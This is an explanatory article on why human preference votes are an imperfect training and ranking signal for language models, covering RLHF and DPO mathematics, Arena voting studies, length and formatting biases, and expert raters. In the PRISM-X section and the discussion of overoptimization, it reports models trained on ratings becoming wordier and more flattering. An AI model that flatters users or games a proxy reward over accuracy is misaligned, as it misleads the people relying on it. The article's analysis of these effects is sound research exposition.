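# Why language models need a quality signal beyond human preference votes

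## How preference votes become a training signal

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Developers then train them to give useful answers, partly by using preference votes. To cast a preference vote, a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Public ranking sites also use preference votes to compare finished models.

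Votes are useful because most people can say which of two answers they like better, even when they could not write a good answer themselves or agree with a stranger on a marking scheme. Votes can also be used for the many requests, such as one for a wedding toast, that have no correct answer to check against. But a vote reflects the whole impression an answer makes, which includes its accuracy and also its surface features, the properties a reader can see without checking the content, such as length, headings, bold text, emoji or a confident tone. The vote doesn't record which of these decided it.

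Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a public site that ranks models by visitors' blind preference votes. In December 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells training data and human evaluations to AI developers, published an example from the site. The winning answer treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer pointed out the difference in volume.

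A 9-inch round pan has a radius of 4.5 inches and an area of π × 4.5², or about 64 square inches. The rectangular pan has an area of 9 × 13 = 117 square inches, so at equal depth it holds about 1.8 times as much batter. Bold type and an assured tone don't affect this calculation, and anyone who does it gets the same result.

Surge AI attributes the vote to the winning answer's more confident appearance. That is a guess, since voters give no reasons and this one may have liked something else in the answer. Surge AI, which disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed, also runs its own leaderboards, so it was attacking a competitor of sorts. The arithmetic is correct regardless, and the voting data record a win for the false answer.

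### From votes to scores

The standard way to train on votes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from human judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Methods in 2026 differ in many details, but this pipeline shows the parts clearly.

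OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these examples to produce a starting model. The contractors then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each prompt. Ranking was a quick way to gather the equivalent of many votes, because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

Further training needs a score for every answer the model tries out, and there are far more answers than 40 people could read. Ouyang and colleagues therefore built a reward model that predicts human choices and used it in place of people during training. They took a language model, removed the final layer that predicts words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

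Some rule has to connect those numbers with votes. The usual one, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out alongside their own method, is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

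An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is measured in logits. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 0.4 logits means winning about 60% of the time, a lead of one logit 73%, and a lead of two logits 88%.

Training then adjusts the reward model until the votes that people cast are as probable as possible under the formula. For each vote, it tries to make the following quantity small:

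loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

If the reward model already scores the winner two logits ahead, the loss is 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scores the winner two logits behind, the loss is 2.13 and the push on the scores is about seven times as strong. So a reward model that had scored the two cake-pan answers correctly would receive a strong push in the wrong direction from that vote. One such vote among tens of thousands does little harm, but a habit that many voters share does more because the pushes add up.

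The formula also bases the difference in reward between two answers on how often people choose one over the other. If people choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, its reward is about 0.4 logits higher. The formula doesn't account for how serious a mistake is, so an answer that gets a drug dose wrong gains the same advantage over its alternative as one that gets a cake pan wrong, if the same share of voters choose it.

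### From scores to a trained model

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, write π for the policy and π₀ for the starting policy. RLHF looks for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The average is over prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy and is zero when the two are identical. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, so an answer that has become ten times as likely has about 2.3β subtracted from its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains that a large β keeps the policy close to its start,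 while a small β lets it move further to increase reward.

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, learned from votes on answers much like those of the starting policy. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from answers the reward model scores accurately. It also preserves variety, since without it the policy could settle on a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimization, which means training so hard on a learned score that the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

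The best policy for this objective has an exact form:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

An answer's new probability is its probability under the starting policy, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. The odds between any two answers therefore change by a factor of exp(reward gap/β). An answer that started with zero probability stays at zero, and the others become more or less likely according to their reward.

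When β is small, even a small reward gap can move a lot of probability. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow during policy training. The size of the gaps matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore agree on the better answer in every pair and still produce different policies. A test that only counts how often a reward model picks the right winner will miss this difference.

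Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so developers approach the best policy in steps. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the need for a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for the best policy so that an answer's reward equals β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so this term cancels and developers can train the policy directly on the votes. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). The policy still learns the voters' tastes, because it is trained on the same votes.

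Preference training can improve accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the contractors who judged the answers had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, unlike visitors who vote on a website.

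### The true reward, the voter and the imitation

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The true reward is the quality that developers want, such as correctness, which is usually impractical to measure on every answer. The voter's judgment is one person's comparison of two answers, made with limited time and knowledge. The reward model's score approximates that judgment. In RLHF, this score is the proxy reward, the number that training maximizes.

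In the cake-pan case, the answer with the correct volumes has the higher true reward, but the voter chose the other. The reward model might score either answer higher, depending on what it has learned from thousands of other votes.

OpenAI's own project shows how human judgment can differ from the true reward even with careful staff. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

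The gap widens when voters hurry. Surge AI's claim that Arena visitors skim for two seconds is polemic rather than measurement, but other projects have had to deal with fast voters. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day voting site that ran online and at COLM, a research conference on language models. The organizers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they dropped all votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. Only 1,291 of 1,685 votes in ordinary battles passed, so the organizers discarded nearly a quarter, even though the voters probably knew more about language models than most people. *CoArena* (2026) describes a similar rule on a site for comparing AI agents, against votes that arrive sooner than anyone could read the two results. Such rules remove votes from people who cannot have read the answers, but still count votes from people who read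 both answers without checking either.

The gap between voters' choices and a reward model's predictions is easier to measure. In the InstructGPT project, contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%. By that standard, the models imitated the contractors well. But these figures don't measure whether the contractors were right, and a model that perfectly imitated the cake-pan voter would repeat that voter's mistake.

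More votes reduce the effect of random noise, but they cannot remove every ambiguity. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, however much of it there is. If the accurate answers in a collection also tend to be the long ones, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length may fit the votes about equally well. The two rewards diverge once the policy starts to produce long answers that are wrong.

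### How votes on Arena reach models

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and opened in April 2023. When it took its present name in January 2026, it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can choose either answer, call a tie or reject both, and then learns the models' names. Voting is voluntary. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. Visitors declared a tie in 17% of them and rated both answers bad in 15%.

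The site ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use, but it gives each model a single score instead of scoring each answer. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise votes because it is hard to set a consistent grading scheme for so many people.

One way votes can shape a model is by serving as training data. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, offered early access to vote data to companies that wanted to improve their models. Today Arena's *How It Works* says that the site shares some visitor feedback with developers for the same purpose, and anyone can download its public datasets. The data are therefore available for training, but it is harder to know how much any one company uses them.

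Votes can also influence training by making a high place in the ranking a target for developers, since it is good publicity. The margins are thin. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points in late November 2026 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 22nd with 1,488. On the chess-style scale that Arena uses, a 39-point gap means that the leader would win about 56% of decisive votes between the two. That is only six more votes in a hundred than an even split, and a more pleasing style may be enough to win them. According to the report, the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

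Developers can work towards this target before release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets a company test several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, normally after each has at least 1,000 votes. A company that releases the variant with the most votes has optimized for votes without training on them, and no KL penalty applies to that choice. Arena treats a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which corrects for a variant that was merely lucky but not for one whose style voters reliably like. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customized "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

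### What makes a quality signal external

If voters, reward models and rankings can all share the same mistake, a developer needs information from another source. An external quality signal is a judgment based on evidence other than the impression an answer makes on a rater. Examples include calculating the areas of the cake pans, running a program to see whether it works, and looking up a cited court case.

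The definition specifies the kind of evidence, not who or what judges it. People can supply external signals when they have the means and the time. The voter in the cake-pan case could have used a calculator or poured water from one pan into the other. An expert's opinion does not automatically qualify. For example, a doctor who skims two answers and picks the one that sounds more professional has cast a preference vote.

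A reward model is automatic, but it still reproduces voters' impressions. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, and some of these provide an external signal while others also reproduce impressions. Fradkin and colleagues had the model GLM 5.2 score the factual accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10, given only the prompt and the answer. The score is external to the extent that the judge works out the areas of the pans or compares a claim with facts it already knows. If a confident tone raises the score, the judge is acting like another voter. The researchers rescored a sample with a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and estimated that the two would place 81% of answers in the same broad band of low, middle or high accuracy. This is useful evidence of consistency, but two judges can also agree because they favor the same style.

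One practical way to test an external signal for correctness is to vary an answer's appearance and content separately. Rewriting the false cake-pan answer in plain, hesitant prose should not change the signal, but correcting the sizes while keeping the confident layout should.

An external signal can still be a poor measure of the true reward. The area calculation doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear or account for the user having only one pan. If a developer trains on it, it too becomes an imperfect proxy reward. For a toast or a joke, much of what the developer wants is a good impression on the reader, which a vote measures directly. Chiang and colleagues defended their site on related grounds, arguing that a definitive correct answer is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish for many complex tasks.

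The same vote can express either kind of judgment. An Arena visitor who asks for a program, runs both versions and votes for the one that works supplies an external quality signal. Another visitor may vote for the same answer because of its tidy headings. The records that Fradkin and colleagues used contain the prompt, the two answers, the models' names and the vote, so the two visitors' votes look the same in the data.

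## What public voters reward: accuracy, length and formatting

A single vote doesn't show why the voter preferred one answer, but many votes together can give a good idea. If the longer of two equally accurate answers keeps winning, voters probably like length or something that comes with it. Two analyses of Arena votes reached nearly opposite conclusions about what voters reward. Surge AI summed up its review of 500 votes as "Confidence beats accuracy. Length beats truth. Formatting beats facts." Fradkin and colleagues analyzed 128,317 votes and found that accuracy affects the vote more than any style feature does.

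### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Besides the cake-pan case, Surge AI's post describes a vote about *The Wizard of Oz*. The winning answer said that Dorothy speaks a line when she first sees the Emerald City, but she actually speaks it on arriving in Oz, as the losing answer said. Surge AI gave two more examples when it launched Antidote, its own leaderboard with expert graders. In one, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The winning answer gave a roadmap with sample portfolios and beat an answer that explained this would take a ten-million-fold return. In the other, the winning answer included made-up company rankings.

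These votes show that false answers can win on Arena, but not how often, because Surge AI picked the examples to make its case. The only figure relevant to frequency is that the company disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it analyzed. Its post doesn't explain how the company chose those votes, who reviewed them or how it counted ties, and the post includes no data.

The meaning of Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate depends on how it treated ties. If it looked only at votes with a winner and picked one answer from each pair, voters who tossed coins would disagree with it 50% of the time. With 500 votes, chance alone could easily move that to 52%, so the votes would contain almost no information about which answer Surge AI thought better. If the sample also included ties and rejections of both answers, two people who chose among the four options at random, in the proportions that Arena visitors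 use, would disagree about 71% of the time. A 52% disagreement rate would then mean that voters and reviewers agreed much more often than they would by chance.

A voter who disagrees with Surge AI isn't always wrong either, although Surge AI headed this part of its post "52% Wrong". Hacker News users debated the post in January 2026, in a thread titled *LMArena is a cancer on AI*. One commenter noted that Arena asks visitors which answer best fits their needs, and that a visitor may need entertainment more than facts. Another said he tests models on niche subjects he knows well, where he can easily spot errors. He may not be typical, but he is a counterexample to Surge AI's claim that voters don't check facts. Surge AI's commercial interest is another reason to want more detail about its method.

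### How much accuracy counts

Fradkin and colleagues used two public Arena datasets, from June to August 2024 and from April to July 2025, and kept the English conversations. These involve 105 language models. For every answer, the researchers recorded thirteen features:

- its length and how easy it is to read
- how many numbered lists, bulleted lists, headers and bold passages it has
- whether it contains a table, emoji or a link
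- whether its tone is positive or negative, and whether it qualifies its claims assertively or tentatively

The AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored factual accuracy separately, with instructions to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A score of 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up.

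The researchers then fitted a choice model, a formula that predicts votes from these properties. It extends the Bradley-Terry model by splitting each answer's score into parts. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

V = style + model effect − w × L(s)

The style part adds up the thirteen features, each multiplied by how much the voter likes it. The model effect covers anything else that makes one language model's answers more popular than another's. L(s) is the loss from scoring s for accuracy instead of a perfect 10, and w, which averages 1, is the weight a voter gives to accuracy. As before, the chance that answer A beats answer B depends on V(A) − V(B), measured in logits. Rejecting both answers is a third option with its own value.

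The researchers assumed only that a lower accuracy score never helps an answer, and they used the votes to estimate the value of each point on the scale. The table gives their estimates for an average voter and an average prompt. The last column follows from the loss and applies when both answers come from the same model and have the same style.

| Accuracy score | Share of answers | Loss in logits | Chance that a perfect answer wins |
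|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 | 53% |
| 8 | 9% | 0.24 | 56% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.29 | 57% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.3 | 79% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.9 | 87% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.9 | 95% |
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 | 99% |

Most of the drop in win rate is at the bottom of the scale. A perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, but an answer scored 7 beats one scored 3 73% of the time. An answer scored 0 almost never beats a good one, although this estimate is imprecise because few answers scored that low.

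The judge gave a score of 5 to an answer that said China's college entrance examination usually takes place on the last weekend of June, then contradicted itself by giving the correct dates, 7 and 8 June, for two years. By these estimates, a fully correct answer in the same style would beat one with a score of 5 only 62% of the time.

An answer one standard deviation longer than another wins 60% of the time, a lead of 0.39 logits. Fradkin and colleagues measured length on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies an answer's length by a fixed amount. The middle 80% of answers ran from 81 to 1,700 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), which suggests that this amount is roughly three. The advantage almost cancels the loss for an accuracy score of 6, so an answer with a minor error can do about as well as a perfect one if it is about three times as long.

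Accuracy still has a larger effect than length overall. Weighting the losses in the table by how often each score occurs gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 logits, twice the effect of length. But this comes mostly from the minority of bad answers. About 69% of answers scored 7 or higher, and between two of those, accuracy can contribute at most 0.29 logits, less than the effect of one standard deviation of length.

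### Why both accounts can be partly right

Even if voters punish gross errors on average, a hundred thousand votes will include many wins for bad answers, like the ones Surge AI published. According to the table, an answer scored 3 beats a perfect one about 21% of the time when the style is the same, and about 29% of the time when the bad answer is also one standard deviation longer.

A simpler count, without the choice model, also partly reconciles the two accounts. Fradkin and colleagues examined 67,321 votes in which the judge gave the two answers different accuracy scores, counting each tie as half a win. The higher-scoring answer won 58% of the time, rising to 64% when the scores fell into different broad bands (0–3, 4–6 and 7–10). These figures contradict the idea that voters generally prefer false answers, but they also show that a single vote is weak evidence of which answer is more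 accurate.

The two answers received the same accuracy score in roughly two-fifths of the battles that ended in a win or a tie. Voters must have based those votes on something else, such as completeness, usefulness or style.

This may have become more common since 2025. Fradkin and colleagues also collected answers from ten of the stronger models in their data, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The judge scored 82% of those answers 7 or higher. It scored 6% of them 3 or lower, compared with about 15% in the full sample. Models released in 2026 are much better. If voters mainly punish gross errors and models make fewer of them, votes will be a weaker measure of accuracy, unless visitors also ask harder questions.

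The evidence that voters overlook small errors is weaker than the evidence that they punish large ones, because the judge is unreliable in the middle of the scale. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored a sample of answers, 91% of those in the high band stayed there, but only 46% of those in the middle band did, with 37% moving up and 17% moving down. The two judges agreed on which answer was better, or that the two were equal, in only 58% of battles. When neither judge rated the answers equal, they agreed on the better one 84% of the time.

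Random errors in a judge's accuracy scores make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. If an answer scored 7 is fully correct, a voter who treats it as equal to a 10 hasn't missed any mistakes. Some of the flat part of the curve may therefore reflect the judge's errors instead of the voters' indifference. Random errors are less likely to explain the steep part, since they would tend to flatten it too.

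The sample is also limited to English and to visitors who choose to vote, some of whom may do so only when an answer particularly pleases them. Their reasons for voting may differ from those of people who use a chatbot at work.

### Length, formatting and confidence

In the larger analysis, length has the clearest effect of the three parts of Surge AI's slogan. Formatting has a much smaller effect once Fradkin and colleagues hold length, accuracy and the other features constant. Increasing bold text by one standard deviation adds 0.06 logits, and the same increase in headers adds only 0.02. A table adds 0.16 logits, enough to win 54% of the time against an otherwise identical answer, and emoji add 0.10.

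The evidence that voters reward confidence is the weakest. Tentative language lowers an answer's score by 0.10 logits, so a tentative answer would win about 47.5% of the time against an otherwise identical one. Assertive language also lowers the score slightly, by 0.05 logits on average. But these measures of language are rough. A separate AI classifier marked only whether each kind was present, which could miss the difference between an answer that is rightly confident and one that bluffs.

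A second analysis gives an order closer to Surge AI's. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, examined 10,000 English conversations from Arena's 2024 data. For each pair of answers, an AI annotator marked which one was longer-winded, more confident, more factually correct and so on. The researchers then compared these marks with the votes and calculated

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs in which the trait differs

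On a strength scale from −1 to 1, more structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, compared with 0.11 for factual correctness and 0.10 for confident statements. Conciseness scored −0.09, and admitting limits or uncertainty scored −0.05.

The formula explains much of the difference between the two rankings. In a made-up example, formatting differs in 90% of pairs and the better-formatted answer wins 60% of those. Agreement beyond chance is then 0.2, so the strength is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Correctness differs in 25% of pairs and the more correct answer wins 70% of those, so the strength is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Formatting has the higher strength because it differs more often, even though voters care more about correctness when the answers differ in it.

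Findeis and colleagues also measured each trait by itself, so their figure for confidence may partly reflect confident answers being longer and more correct. Fradkin and colleagues separated the traits, so their estimates are better evidence of how an extra table or a firmer tone would affect votes. The strength figures describe what the winning answers in a dataset tend to look like, which is also what a reward model learns from.

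Neither analysis shows that a preference for length is a mistake. Fradkin and colleagues scored accuracy but not completeness, so their estimate of how much voters reward length does not separate useful detail from padding. Someone who asks how to treat a burn may be right to prefer an accurate 300-word answer to an accurate 30-word one.

French votes offer some support for this reading. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning when the answers were shorter than the median, but only 6.3% higher odds when they were already long. Readers who wanted complete answers would show this pattern, since the first extra paragraph usually adds more than the tenth, while readers who were impressed by length itself might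 continue to reward it. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or completeness, and they caution that their results are associations.

### Tastes that divide voters

The average preference for a style feature can hide strong disagreement among users. Fradkin and colleagues assumed that users' tastes for each feature follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation. For tables, the mean is 0.16 logits and the standard deviation is 0.78, so an estimated 42% of users prefer an answer without a table. An estimated 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers.

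They also estimated that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while the user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A version that allowed negative weights fitted the votes about as well, and in it 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers. Another version divided users into three groups and fitted the votes better than either. It put 35% of users at nearly zero and 48% at about a fifth of the average weight. The remaining 17% had 5.3 times the average weight, so they supplied about nine-tenths of the total weight on accuracy.

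In all these versions, concern for accuracy seems to vary widely, but the exact share of indifferent users is uncertain. The researchers treated every vote as independent, so the variation may not be only between people. The same person might check one answer carefully and glance at the next. Some of the apparent indifference may come from the judge's errors on answers that are hard to grade.

The effects of accuracy and length also depend on the prompt. Voters penalize errors less on prompts where long and heavily formatted answers tend to win. Moving one standard deviation towards such prompts cuts the penalty for inaccuracy by 42%, so that a perfect answer beats one scored 7 only 54% of the time. On another group of prompts, length helps more than usual, and an answer one standard deviation longer wins 66% of the time instead of 60%.

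Because of such differences, a single ranking is of limited use to any one person. In simulations with the ten stronger models, Fradkin and colleagues found that 53% of users had a different best model from the average user. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, computed Bradley-Terry rankings for individual users and found that, for most of them, these had almost nothing in common with the overall ranking. They call a single leaderboard "actively misleading" for choosing a model. A vote against the majority may therefore accurately record someone's taste. Taste can justify a vote about emoji or tables, but not a vote for an answer that gets the area of a cake pan wrong.

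### Votes on other platforms

Results from a different site can help show whether these habits are specific to Arena's anonymous visitors. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival platform that collects votes during ordinary chats. The application occasionally asks a user to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model, without showing which is which. The user can skip the comparison before seeing the answers. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that participants are unpaid volunteers who get free access to leading models. Scale AI sells labeled training data, so it too has a commercial interest in evaluation.

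These users also favored long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, and models that write long answers may also be better in other ways. When Scale AI adjusted its ranking for length, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models often write long answers, and the drop suggests that length had raised their rankings.

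Formatting also mattered. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text without headings or bold type, and it rose from ninth place to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after the company adjusted for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but says that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be the real cause.

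About 89% of the platform's users had a college degree, and their median age was 31. Users who took part in fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95% of the votes. The preference for length is therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of education or a few very active voters. But Scale AI didn't measure accuracy, so its data can't be used to tell how often users chose a longer answer over a more correct one.

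Compar:IA's French voters also rewarded formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning when they adjusted for the model and other formatting. The figure fell to 11% when they also adjusted for length and language, equivalent to a win rate of about 53% instead of 50%. Varied vocabulary had a somewhat stronger association, at 17%. More bold text was associated with higher odds of winning in every subject they examined, including health and law, although the estimates for some smaller subjects were uncertain.

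Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. One standard deviation more bold text went with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. The figure for length fell only from 10.9% to 7.7%, a change small enough to be chance. People who continue a conversation may read more closely and so be less impressed by bold type. Because they chose to continue, they may also differ from other voters in what they ask and why they came.

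## What careful and expert raters reward

Fradkin and colleagues found that Arena's voters value accuracy most but also reward style. Voters may reward style partly because they judge in haste, since they are unpaid and lose nothing by choosing a bad answer. If so, style should matter less to paid participants, people who have to use the answer themselves, and experts who judge questions in their own field. Researchers have studied all three groups.

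### What people say they value and what they rate highly

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what 1,500 paid participants, born in 75 countries, said they wanted from AI models and how they then rated real answers. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. Participants first used sliders to show how much it mattered to them that a model is factual, safe, creative and so on. They then typically held six conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", stored as a score from 1 to 100. Nobody told participants what a good answer should look like. The researchers instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings.

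*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the importance that 1,396 participants assigned to different qualities, using sliders, with their ratings of 29,347 answers. On average, participants gave factuality an importance of 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness at 89.6. The survey did not ask about length or formatting.

The researchers measured twelve features of each answer and estimated how each feature was related to the rating. They compared only answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question could not distort the result. They also adjusted for the answer's position on the screen and the model that wrote it. The table gives the main estimates, each adjusted for the other features.

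| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence (no broken-off or repetitive text) | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, despite the 50-word instruction. But a difference of one standard deviation in length corresponded to only about a tenth of the typical 52-point gap between the best- and worst-rated answers to a prompt. Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%, leaving about three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

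Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so factual correctness may partly explain the preference for longer ones. Chen and colleagues estimated factuality by counting numbers and capitalized words, but made-up dates and names would also raise that count. They found that people who say they value factuality also reward length, but this doesn't show that they reward length at the expense of factuality.

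### Inferring quality from visible cues

To explain why people might do both, Chen and colleagues use the lens model of judgment, which they trace to the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's 1955 work. A judge often can't observe the quality that matters and has to infer it from visible cues. A home buyer, for example, can't see the wiring and may judge the house by its fresh paint. A cue is useful if it correlates with the quality, but it misleads a judge who relies on it more than the correlation justifies. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject can't tell whether an answer is true, but can see that it is long and well organized.

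PRISM offers some support for this account. After each conversation, participants rated their preferred answer on each attribute. They tended to rate longer answers as more "factual and informative", with an association of 0.09 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.01 for the count of numbers and capitalized words. Lists and headings were associated with higher perceived helpfulness, at 0.07. These associations are small, and the one with length may be partly justified. The survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and the median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one could easily have contained more information.

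On this account, a person who values factuality can reward length in the belief that they are rewarding factuality. The slider results are consistent with this. Participants who gave an attribute higher priority did not, on average, give more weight to the text measure meant to capture it, but they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that attribute. Their stated values therefore seem to guide their ratings, but through an impression of quality that may be wrong.

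Part of the preference for longer answers is also deliberate. In their written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, while at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. The cap on length may have increased the demand for detail, and it cut off 12.9% of answers in mid-sentence. The effect might be weaker for the much longer answers that models wrote in 2026.

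People don't seem to turn against the traits they reward after spending more time with the models. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 participants two years after the original study to talk with four models side by side, for at least two minutes on each of four topics. Participants preferred two models trained on the PRISM ratings to the Llama model both were built from. The training had made these two models wordier and more likely to flatter or agree with the user and to seek a personal relationship. One of them was trained on each participant's own ratings as well as everyone else's, but this added little, so a mismatch between individual tastes and the average can't explain much of the result.

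### When people have to use the answer

A person who must act on an answer has good reason to choose well. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people a set of 300 problems, half multi-step math and half trivia. For each problem, a language model wrote two plans that listed steps towards the answer without revealing it. Participants read both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly.

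The site then assigned one of the two plans at random, regardless of which one the participant had picked. Participants followed it one step at a time, using a calculator for math or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to find the answer. They earned $1 per problem or course credit, and the twelve most accurate and fastest received another $50. The researchers removed seven people who failed attention checks.

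This produced 5,584 comparisons of plans and 4,388 attempts to use one. To judge which plan in a pair was more helpful, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a question from the skill of the people who answer it. The part that deals with accuracy is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the participant's skill, β is how difficult the problem is when using that plan, and γ sets how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula models the time taken. Both plans in a pair are for the same problem, so the plan with the lower β is more helpful.

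The plan that most participants preferred was the more helpful one in 52% of math problems and 55.7% of trivia problems. Random guessing would get 50%, and with 150 problems of each kind, chance alone could move either result by about 8 points. GPT-4o, which judged the plans without using them, picked the more helpful one in 58.7% of math problems and 56.3% of trivia problems. None of the six reward models the researchers tried did better than 60%.

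Noise accounts for some of this. Each plan had only eight or nine attempts on average, so the researchers must sometimes have labeled the wrong plan as more helpful. Even someone who always knew the better plan would disagree with some of those labels. In many pairs, the two plans may also have been about equally good. Balepur and colleagues report a clear gap in accuracy and speed between the better and worse plans, but they sorted the plans by those same results, which would create a gap even if every difference were due to chance.

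The random assignment allows a test that doesn't depend on the labels. If participants could tell which plan would help them, those who received their chosen plan should have done better than those who received the one they had rejected. Balepur and colleagues found few differences in accuracy or speed between the two groups, though small benefits could have gone unnoticed. The result also counts against the idea that people disagree about plans because each knows what works for them.

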